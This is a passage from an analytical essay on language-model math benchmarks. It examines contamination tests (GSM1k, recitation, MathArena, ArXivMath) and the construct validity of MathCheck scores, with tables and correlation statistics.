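*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, treats the link as a reason for concern about exposure to GSM8K, but not as proof that exposure caused the gaps. *Excess Separability* adds that the models could have learned the surface conventions of GSM8K, or that GSM1k could be harder in some way the researchers didn't match. Learning the conventions would still be benchmark overfitting even if no question had leaked, but a difference in difficulty would not. To check for a mismatch, the proposal has a program try to tell the two sets apart by superficial features. If the program is right only about half the time, the matching worked.

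GSM1k also can't detect the effect of practice on similar problems, which raises both scores.

### Reciting the rest of a question

A more direct test gives the model only the beginning of a benchmark question. One prompt in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) was "For how many positive integers *n* > 1 is". Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B completed the question, which asks when 2<sup>24</sup> is a perfect *n*th power, and then gave the correct answer, 7. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B generated a different question.

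Wu and colleagues gave three models the first 60% of each question in six benchmarks. The table shows the percentage of questions the models completed word for word. MATH-500 is a set of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| Minerva Math | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
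| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The Qwen models reproduced the exact ending of half the questions in MATH-500, which is too many to be guesswork, so they must have seen many of them in training. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also answered 53.6% of the shortened MATH-500 questions correctly, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, one of the two benchmarks newer than the models, it answered only 2.0% correctly.

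The test becomes less reliable when the model is given more of the question, because some endings are easy to guess. Given the first 80%, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 16.7% of the AIME 2025 questions and Llama completed 10%, although neither can have been trained on them. This matters for a claim in Robert and Qader (2026), *One Symptom, Three Levers*, that some models can complete half of AIME 2024 from memory. In the results above, the figure is 20%, and it reaches half only when the model is given 80% of the question.

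A model's ability to recite a question is strong evidence of a leak, but it shows little about how much the leak raised the score, because the model might have solved the problem anyway. A model that fails to recite a question could still have seen a reworded version. GSM1k, by contrast, estimates the size of the inflation but doesn't identify its cause.

Wu and colleagues used the leak to explain a puzzling result in reinforcement learning. Rewarding Qwen2.5 at random, or for wrong answers, raises its score on MATH-500, but the same training barely changes Llama's score or lowers it. They think random rewards strengthen outputs that were already probable, which brings out memorised answers. To test this, they wrote a program that generates long arithmetic expressions, which no model could have memorised. On these, Qwen improved steadily with correct rewards but not reliably with random ones,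 and it quickly got worse when they rewarded only wrong answers.

This fits their explanation but doesn't quite prove it. Long sums with answers such as 8586.00036544592 are very different from competition problems, and the researchers had to reward the model for coming close because it was almost never exactly right. Part of the gain on MATH-500 also had nothing to do with memory. The standard chat format had lowered the untrained model's score, and training largely restored it to its level without that format. Scoring the randomly rewarded model on new competition problems would be a fairer test.

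### Planting test items on purpose

When test items leak into training data by accident, nobody knows what the model would have scored without them. Researchers can measure this when they put the items there themselves. If they then change the items, they can also check whether a perturbation test detects the known leak.

The experiments by Schaeffer and colleagues and by Singh did this, with very different results. Rewording the MATH problems or changing their numbers removed almost all of the gain that Schaeffer and colleagues had planted, so a perturbation test would have easily detected that leak. In Singh's four-option programming tasks, nearly all of the gain remained after paraphrasing, so a tester who compared the originals with the paraphrases would probably have concluded that neither model was contaminated. Even the deeper change to the tasks would have exposed only part of the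 leak.

The answer format may explain the difference. A model that has to write out a whole solution from memory can go wrong at any step, while a vague memory may be enough to choose between four options. Schaeffer's models were also very small.

Testing a model on newly written items can also fail to detect overfitting. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on near-copies of half the MuSR puzzles, its score rose just as much on the other half. The other half served as new puzzles in the same style, so a test modelled on GSM1k would have found no gap between the original puzzles and new ones.

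The dispute is mostly about models like Phi-2, which can solve perhaps half the problems and may have seen the rest. Neither Schaeffer nor Singh tested this case. Schaeffer's models could solve almost no competition problems without having seen them, and nobody could work out the answers to Singh's tasks. The obvious experiment is to take a model like Phi-2, record its score, add a known number of test problems to its training data, and check whether its score on the variants stays the same.

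The closest result to this is MetaMath's in MATH-Perturb. Huang and colleagues knew which problems came from MATH's training set, and simple edits lowered the model's score only on those. This is good evidence that such edits can detect heavy memorisation, but MetaMath's score fell much more than any model's did in GSM1k, so the same test might still miss a leak that raises a score by only 3 or 4 points.

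### Competitions held after training

Mathematics competitions supply new problems every year, and their organisers try hard to make them original. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested models within hours or days of each competition, before a developer could add the problems to the training data. It covered more than 50 models and 162 problems from seven competitions.

They also used the new competitions to check the old ones for leaked problems. Because the 2024 and 2025 versions of a competition may differ in difficulty, they used human contestants' scores to predict each model's 2024 score from its 2025 score. Many models scored higher on AIME 2024 than predicted, often by 10% to 20%, and one Qwen model, QwQ-32B-Preview, by about 40%. The differences were much smaller for HMMT, a less famous competition that developers are less likely to have in their training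 data.

The method assumes that if a year is harder for people, it is harder for models by the same amount. The HMMT results make a mismatch a less likely explanation, because it would have to affect one competition and not the other. Sample size is a bigger worry, because AIME has only 30 problems a year and each is worth 3.3 points. Robert and Qader report that two runs of the same model can differ by as much as 15 points. Balunovic and colleagues averaged four attempts at every problem, which makes each score steadier but doesn't add problems. The pattern across many models is therefore more convincing than a 10-point gap for a single model.

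AIME 2024 also allows a rough comparison with templates. Changing the numbers in its problems lowered the loose score by 2.8 points for o4-mini-high and 4.5 points for DeepSeek-R1-0528. If the inflation is 10% to 20% for similar models, changing the numbers detects only a small part of it. This would fit Balunovic and colleagues' argument that a changed problem still needs the same line of reasoning as the original. The comparison is only suggestive, though, because the two studies may not cover the same models.

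New competition problems sometimes resemble ones already online. Researchers found similar versions of 8 AIME 2025 problems and 1 HMMT 2025 problem. Most of these problems were easy and made little difference to the results.

Contamination was not the main reason for models' progress in 2024 and 2025. On HMMT 2025, models from before September 2024 scored less than 10%, while reasoning models did far better, including some released before the competition. Those models may have had inflated scores on AIME 2024, but they could also solve hard problems they had never seen.

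### Questions from new research papers

By 2026 the best models were scoring high on math competitions. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes how MathArena stopped using the competitions because of these scores and fears of contamination, and turned to research papers instead.

The ArXivMath test gets new questions from recent papers almost every month. A language model reads the papers and drafts questions that each have a single answer, and a person checks them. Of the 57 questions in the August 2026 edition, 25 came from papers that had settled an open problem. The models being tested can run programs but can't use the internet, so they can't look up the papers. The researchers retire the questions after three months.

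A second test, BrokenArXiv, asks the model to try to prove a claim that a new paper has refuted. The model gets 3 points for saying that the claim is false, 2 for admitting that it can't prove it, 1 for quietly proving something else and 0 for a false proof. It resembles MathCheck's answerable judging, except that nobody warns the model that the question may be faulty. These are the results by month, in per cent:

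| Model | ArXivMath: Aug. | Sept. | Oct. | BrokenArXiv: Aug. | Sept. | Oct. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.5 | 91.5 | 90.4 | 86.3 | 82.7 | 80.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.0 | 82.1 | 79.8 | 77.4 | 76.7 | 77.8 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 82.5 | 87.7 | 83.0 | 54.2 | 49.7 | 39.8 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.9 | 64.2 | 45.7 | 64.3 | 63.5 | 58.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 | 43.9 | 45.3 | 38.3 | 46.7 | 49.7 | 49.7 |

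If a model had seen the answers to older editions, its score should drop on the first edition after its release. Dekoninck and colleagues report that scores before and after release are almost always very consistent, so leaks seem to have had little effect. Kimi fell 18.5 points in October, while the other four models lost between 1 and 7. Each month has only about 50 questions, so Kimi's larger drop could easily be chance.

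Gemini 4 Argon solved more than 80% of the research questions, but on BrokenArXiv it scored well below the 66.7% that a model would get by always saying it could not solve the problem. Zhou and colleagues saw the same pattern in models such as Qwen1.5 72B, which solved problems well but judged them badly, and took it as a sign of tuning to the original benchmark. Here, though, the questions come from papers only weeks or months old, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain the high solving score. A model can evidently do much better at one task than another without having seen the test.

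New questions don't remove the effect of practice either. Dekoninck and colleagues used the same method to make almost 6,000 questions from older papers, and trained a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, on a larger model's answers to them. On later questions, the small model's score rose by 2.8 points on ArXivMath and by 10.6 points on a true-or-false version of BrokenArXiv. It may have learned some mathematics, or just what this kind of question is like. A developer could train a model this way to improve its MathArena score without seeing any test questions.

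### Problems that nobody had solved

Models can be tested on problems with no known answer. In February 2026, a challenge called First Proof gave entrants a week to have their models solve ten research questions, which mathematicians had chosen because they were unlikely to be in the training data. The models solved more than half, with varying amounts of human help, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026).

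Models have since solved well-known open problems. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* gives the unit distance problem as an example of a significant result that AI reached on its own by July 2026. In August, OpenAI announced that an internal version of its Astra model had produced results on ten more open problems. Finding the solutions cost about $2,000, according to a company statement quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

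A model can't have memorised the answer to a problem that nobody had solved. These results therefore refute the broad claim that language models can only repeat solutions from their training data, at least for the strongest systems. But this argument holds only if the problems really were unsolved. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a list of problems posed by Paul Erdős, and 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that some of these had solutions that were years old, so a model could have found an answer in its training data that the list had missed.

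Open problems are much less useful for detecting benchmark overfitting. Developers usually announce only the problems their models solved, so there is no score to compare with a benchmark score. The successes also come from a few of the most capable systems, and overfitting could have raised their scores on school problems only a little. A success by Astra is no evidence about a 7-billion-parameter model that scores 80% on GSM8K, and most of the overfitting that GSM1k revealed was in models of that size.

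## Does a checklist score measure mathematical ability?

Zhou and colleagues claim that MathCheck exposes overfitting and that its scores reflect a model's real mathematical ability better than ordinary benchmark scores do. Nobody can observe ability directly, so the claim about ability needs indirect evidence. Psychologists had the same problem with tests of intelligence and personality, and AI researchers have begun to borrow their standards.

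### The evidence a test needs

Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, start from the conclusion someone wants to draw from a score. Suppose a model does well on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Concluding that it can also solve textbook problems in linear algebra goes only a little beyond that result, and a tester can check it directly. Concluding that the model reasons about mathematics like a human expert goes much further, because reasoning is a construct, an abstract quality that shows only through its effects. The paper quotes the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl, who wrote in 1955 that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences".

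Their framework has several kinds of validity, which apply to MathCheck as follows:

| Kind of validity | Question about MathCheck | Evidence from Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Do the items cover mathematical ability? | Four tasks, on school word problems and geometry |
| Criterion | Does the score predict a result that matters outside the test? | Agreement with GSM1k |
| Structural | Do the cells relate to each other as the theory predicts? | Most general models score about the same in every cell |
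| Convergent | Does the score agree with other measures of mathematical ability? | Agreement with GSM1k and with compression of maths papers |
| Discriminant | Does it differ from measures of other things, such as general ability? | None |
| External | Does the result hold for other problems and settings? | A second version, for geometry |
| Consequential | What happens once developers aim for a high score? | None |

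This is more than many benchmarks offer. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks. Only 53.4% of the benchmark papers gave any evidence of construct validity, 32.4% compared models with people, and 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty. These shares are approximate, because reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately.

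Bean and colleagues also assess GSM8K. They consider it a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school maths questions, but want more clarity when people treat it as a measure of logical reasoning. MathCheck-GSM uses the same problems, so this caution applies to it too.

### Agreement with GSM1k

Zhou and colleagues treat GSM1k, the newly written counterpart to GSM8K, as a stand-in for true ability because its problems were private. They compared scores for 13 models. GSM8K scores had a correlation of 0.880 with GSM1k, and MathCheck scores had a correlation of 0.912. (A correlation of 1 would put the models on a straight line.)

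With 13 models, neither correlation is precise. The 95% confidence interval is 0.64 to 0.96 for GSM8K and 0.73 to 0.97 for MathCheck. Both correlations come from the same models, so a proper test of the difference also depends on the correlation between GSM8K and MathCheck scores. The *p*-value is about 0.57 if that correlation is 0.9 and about 0.44 if it is 0.95, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The models also aren't independent, since three are versions of Claude 3 and two are versions of Mixtral 8x7B.

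GSM8K's correlation of 0.880 is also surprisingly low. In the GSM1k paper's results, no model's scores on the two sets differed by much more than 8 points. For the eight models in the earlier table whose answers the marking program could read, the correlation is 0.99. Zhou and colleagues may have used GSM8K scores obtained with other prompts, which would lower the correlation for reasons unrelated to overfitting. They name DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL as a model with an inflated GSM8K score, but with the same prompt for both sets, it scored only 6.4 points lower on GSM1k.

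A correlation can also be lower when scores are close together near the top of the scale. Across all eight of those models the correlation is 0.99, but among the five that scored above 80% on GSM8K it is 0.82. The tests are the same, but these five models score so similarly that small differences between the two tests can change their order. Psychologists call this restriction of range, and Salaudeen and colleagues list it among the threats to validity.

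Most of the models that Zhou and colleagues compare score in the top half of the GSM8K scale. MathCheck's harder tasks spread their scores out, which could raise its correlation even if no model had overfitted. A harder fixed benchmark would also correct this crowding. To show that the checklist itself helps, Zhou and colleagues would have to compare MathCheck with an ordinary test that spreads the scores out equally well.

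### Compression as a stand-in for ability

The second comparison avoids questions and answers altogether. A language model gives a probability to each possible next token, and a standard coding method can use these probabilities to compress a text. A token with probability *p* takes about −log<sub>2</sub> *p* bits, so a token the model thought had a 1 in 2 chance costs one bit and a 1 in 1,024 surprise costs ten. Compression loss is the average cost per character:

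loss = −(1/*C*) Σ log<sub>2</sub> *p*(*x*<sub>*i*</sub> | *x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>*i*−1</sub>),

where *C* is the number of characters. Zhou and colleagues used research papers tagged as mathematics on the preprint site arXiv. At a loss of 0.50, a paper of 100,000 characters shrinks to 6,250 bytes, and at 0.38 to 4,750 bytes. That is roughly the range of the models they tested.

The argument for using compression as a measure of ability is that a model can predict the next line of a proof better if it can follow the proof. Compression also has no question format for a model to practise. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier work that found an almost linear relationship between compression and ability.

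However, much of a mathematics paper is ordinary English, standard notation and references, which a model can predict without following the argument. The loss is also almost the same calculation that the GSM1k paper used to look for leaked questions, and a model trained on these particular papers would have an unusually low loss on them.

Across 13 base models, the correlation with compression loss was −0.822 for GSM8K and −0.915 for MathCheck (negative because a lower loss is better). This difference is larger than the one for GSM1k, but the confidence intervals overlap widely, from −0.50 to −0.94 for GSM8K and from −0.73 to −0.97 for MathCheck. The *p*-value for the difference is about 0.13 if GSM8K and MathCheck have a correlation of 0.9 with each other, and about 0.04 if that correlation is 0.95. The difference may be real, but 13 models are too few to establish it.

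The Qwen models are the best evidence for Zhou and colleagues' view. They scored much higher on GSM8K than their compression of research papers would predict, while their MathCheck scores were in line with it. This fits the idea that Qwen had been trained on problems like those in GSM8K. But a model could also be better at school arithmetic than at predicting research papers without having overfitted.

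The comparison is less informative about the judging tasks, because many base models can hardly do them. Of the 13, only Llama 2 70B, Mixtral 8x7B and DeepSeek-Math-7B have published scores for each task. They average between 42 and 46 on the three judging tasks, where guessing would give about 41. If the others are similar, the models' MathCheck scores differ mainly in the part that tests solving.

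### General ability and mathematical ability

Even a perfect correlation with compression wouldn't show that MathCheck measures mathematical ability in particular. Large models trained on a lot of text tend to be better at almost everything, so vocabulary test scores would probably also rise with MathCheck scores.

Psychologists often use factor analysis to look for a few underlying abilities that explain many test scores. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, applied it to results from a public leaderboard and found a single dominant factor, which appeared to be little more than a measure of model size. Kearns's alternative lets size influence the abilities and the abilities influence the scores, with some measurement error. It removed the dominant factor and predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than an existing method based on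 scaling laws.

A tester can make a simpler correction for size. If *r*<sub>MC</sub> is the correlation between MathCheck and compression (with the sign reversed), and *r*<sub>MS</sub> and *r*<sub>CS</sub> are their correlations with size, the correlation that remains among models of equal size is

(*r*<sub>MC</sub> − *r*<sub>MS</sub> *r*<sub>CS</sub>) / √((1 − *r*<sub>MS</sub>²)(1 − *r*<sub>CS</sub>²)).

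The correlation *r*<sub>MC</sub> of 0.915 could come mostly from model size. For example, if both measures had a hypothetical correlation of 0.9 with size, controlling for size would reduce the correlation between them to 0.55. If both had a correlation of 0.95 with size, it would fall to 0.13.

Six of the 13 models have between 6 and 8 billion parameters. Comparing only those would remove most of the effect of size, but six is a very small sample. A larger study could also include tests of unrelated skills. The evidence that MathCheck measures mathematical ability would be stronger if its scores correlated more closely with scores on new maths problems than with scores on, say, a history quiz.

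### Sixteen cells in one score

MathCheck's overall score gives 16 cells equal weight as parts of one ability. Zhou and colleagues' published results allow a rough check of whether the cells measure the same ability. Across the 26 models in the text version, scores on the three judging tasks correlate with each other at 0.86 to 0.91, but with the solving score at 0.69 to 0.79. Models that do well on one judging task usually do well on the others, and their solving scores are a weaker guide to how well they judge.

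Judging solutions may therefore be a partly separate skill. Or the judging tasks may share a non-mathematical requirement, such as an instruction to do something other than solve the problem. Bean and colleagues recommend testing such requirements separately and giving the model another attempt if its answer is in the wrong format. For MathCheck, a tester could use the outcome-judging prompt to ask whether "2 + 1 = 4" is correct. A model that can add but fails this test has a problem with the task format.

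That would matter to a developer who needs a grader, but it says little about whether the model understands the mathematics.

The average also combines different units, so a ten-point gain on outcome judging is not the same amount of progress as a ten-point gain on solving.

Weighting the four tasks equally is also a choice, and it affects the ranking. If solving counted for half the score instead of a quarter, o1-preview would fall from first place to third, behind o1-mini and GPT-4o, though the three would be within about half a point of each other. GPT-4o's larger lead over Qwen1.5 72B would hold under any weights because GPT-4o scored higher on all four tasks.

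Bean and colleagues accept that combining several measures can be useful when no single one is adequate, which supports reporting an average. They also recommend measuring the parts of a composite ability separately. Zhou and colleagues do publish the score for each cell, so a reader who distrusts the average can ignore it.

The choice of cells is harder to justify. Zhou and colleagues chose four tasks that are useful to developers and have answers that a program can mark. They could equally have asked a model to explain a solution, estimate an answer or write a new problem. They could also have added a version with new numbers. An equally reasonable grid could produce a different ranking of models.

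There is also no human comparison to show how uneven a profile is normal for someone who understands the mathematics.

Checklist scores depend heavily on content, even when the four tasks are the same. GPT-4o's overall score was 26.7 points lower on geometry than on text. Claude 3 Opus scored 8.5 points higher than Claude 3 Sonnet on text but 2.7 points lower on geometry. Part of the difference comes from having to read diagrams, but "mathematical ability" is still too broad a name for either score. Neither version requires a proof, a definition or a new idea, so a high score is very weak evidence that a model can do research.

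### What happens when models train on checklists

A developer can train a model on checklist items as easily as on GSM8K. Salaudeen and colleagues warn that training towards a poorly chosen measure can become "teaching to the test". If developers follow Zhou and colleagues' advice to use more varied training data, and also add judging tasks, MathCheck scores should rise. That rise might reflect better mathematical ability or just practice at judging.

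Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023), in *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning*, measured this for the original CheckList tests. They trained BERT, an early and much smaller language model, on a mixture of ordinary data and checklist items. Then they tested it on items that were increasingly unlike the ones it had practised. These are the shares of tests passed, in per cent, worked out from their published combined scores:

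| What the model had not seen in training | Sentiment | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|
| Any checklist items | 61 | 56 |
| The particular items, though it had practised the same test | 97 | 98 |
| The test, such as swapping people's names | 91 | 54 |
| The whole capability, such as fairness | 71 | 52 |
| The whole type of test, such as invariance | 59 | 50 |

Some of what the model learned in sentiment analysis carried over to new tests and new capabilities, but almost nothing did in reading comprehension. There, the model passed 98% of tests of the kinds it had practised but did no better than before on other kinds, so the 98% alone would be a badly misleading measure of its ability.

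The result was worse when the last stage of training used checklist items alone. The reading model still passed about 90% of the kinds of test it had practised, but by a method that did not work on the ordinary benchmark, where its exact-match score fell from 84.58% to 3.82%.

In a similar experiment in mathematics, Mirzadeh and colleagues trained Phi-3.5 on 10,000 problems from P1, the version of GSM-Symbolic with one extra clause. These problems came from 50 templates that they didn't use for testing. The model got slightly better at new P1 problems and worse at P2, which has two extra clauses. They conclude that more training data won't improve language models' reasoning.

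The experiment supports a narrower conclusion because the 10,000 problems contained only 50 basic situations, about 200 copies of each, and the result comes from one small model. Phi-4-mini-reasoning's much better result on P2 suggests that other kinds of training help.

Researchers have since made variants specifically for training. *Toward Automated Robustness Evaluation of Mathematical Reasoning* (Hou, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) uses one language model to rewrite a problem up to 15 times, until the model being tested gets it wrong, and to check that the meaning hasn't changed. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on GSM8K falls from 92.3% to 48.6% in this test. Because one wrong answer is enough to fail a problem, a model that failed a random one in 24 rewrites would also fail nearly half the problems.

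Training on this tool's variants made models more robust to its changes. Since Hou and colleagues used the same method to make the training and test problems, the gain could come from learning how the tool changes problems rather than from better reasoning. *Seirênes* (2026) is better designed to separate these explanations, because it trains a model on distractions the model generates itself, then tests it on other researchers' altered problems and on distractions written with separate prompts. A gain on those tests is much harder to explain as familiarity with one style of distraction.

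Practising the underlying skill can help without any variants. *Integrating Arithmetic Learning Improves Mathematical Reasoning in Smaller Models* (2025) reports the effect of adding plain arithmetic exercises to a small model's training:

| Training | Original GSM8K problems | GSM-Symbolic | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without arithmetic | 15.3 | 8.5 | 44.4% |
| With arithmetic | 22.0 | 16.3 | 25.9% |

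The fall only shrinks from 6.8 to 5.7 points. The relative fall shrinks much more, but mainly because the scores are higher. The gain on GSM-Symbolic is more convincing, as accuracy almost doubled even though the added exercises were not variants of its problems. This gain also supports the idea that weak arithmetic causes some of the trouble with new numbers.

These studies suggest a way to tell whether training has taught a skill. A developer could train a model on three of MathCheck's tasks and test it on the fourth, using seed problems from outside GSM8K. The model has probably learned something general if it also improves on the fourth task and keeps its score on ordinary problems, but not if it improves only on the parts of the checklist it practised. Zhou and colleagues suggest making new items with the same procedure, which guards against memorised answers but not against practice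 at the format.

The training would also need problems where the usual method fails. Otherwise, training on thousands of variants with the same solution method could strengthen the tendency Huang and colleagues found to apply a memorised method where it no longer works.

### What a pass or a failure shows

A result is informative if it is much more likely under one explanation than under another. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model has a skill or has only overfit the benchmark. The table gives invented probabilities of passing a checklist and the resulting change in the odds that the model has the skill.

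| Checklist | Chance of passing with the skill | Chance of passing with familiarity only | Effect of a pass on the odds | Effect of a failure on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New and clear | 95% | 30% | × 3.2 | ÷ 14 |
| Widely used in training | 95% | 85% | × 1.1 | ÷ 3 |
| New, with many ambiguous items | 60% | 20% | × 3 | ÷ 2 |

Failing a new, clear checklist is much stronger evidence about a model's mathematical ability than passing it, because a skilled model would rarely fail. Once developers train the model on the checklist, passing is almost no evidence of ability, but failing is still some evidence that the model lacks it, because the model failed despite practice.

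A failure is weak evidence about a model's mathematical ability if skilled models often fail for other reasons, such as a badly worded question, a refusal or a limit on the length of the answer. Testers should therefore read the wrong answers and check that the model attempted the right task before drawing conclusions from a failure.

Some kinds of failure are better evidence of overfitting than others. MetaMath 13B's failures on simple edits of its own training problems are good evidence of it. DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL's failures at judging suggest that it would make a poor grader, but not that it memorised GSM8K.

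A pass can also rule out some explanations. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B scored above 90 on MathCheck in 2024, when it was new. They could not have found the wrong step in a newly written solution by recalling memorised GSM8K answers, so they must have been able to do a good deal of school mathematics in unfamiliar forms. They may still have seen the GSM8K questions, and they may have been trained on judging tasks.

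The same score is weaker evidence of mathematical ability for a model released in 2026, because the items have been public for two years. The model's working can then provide better evidence. Nwadike and colleagues recommend checking that each step is correct, then changing a step to see whether the final answer changes. If it doesn't, the model probably didn't use the written steps to reach its answer, and a correct solution is weak evidence of how it reasoned.
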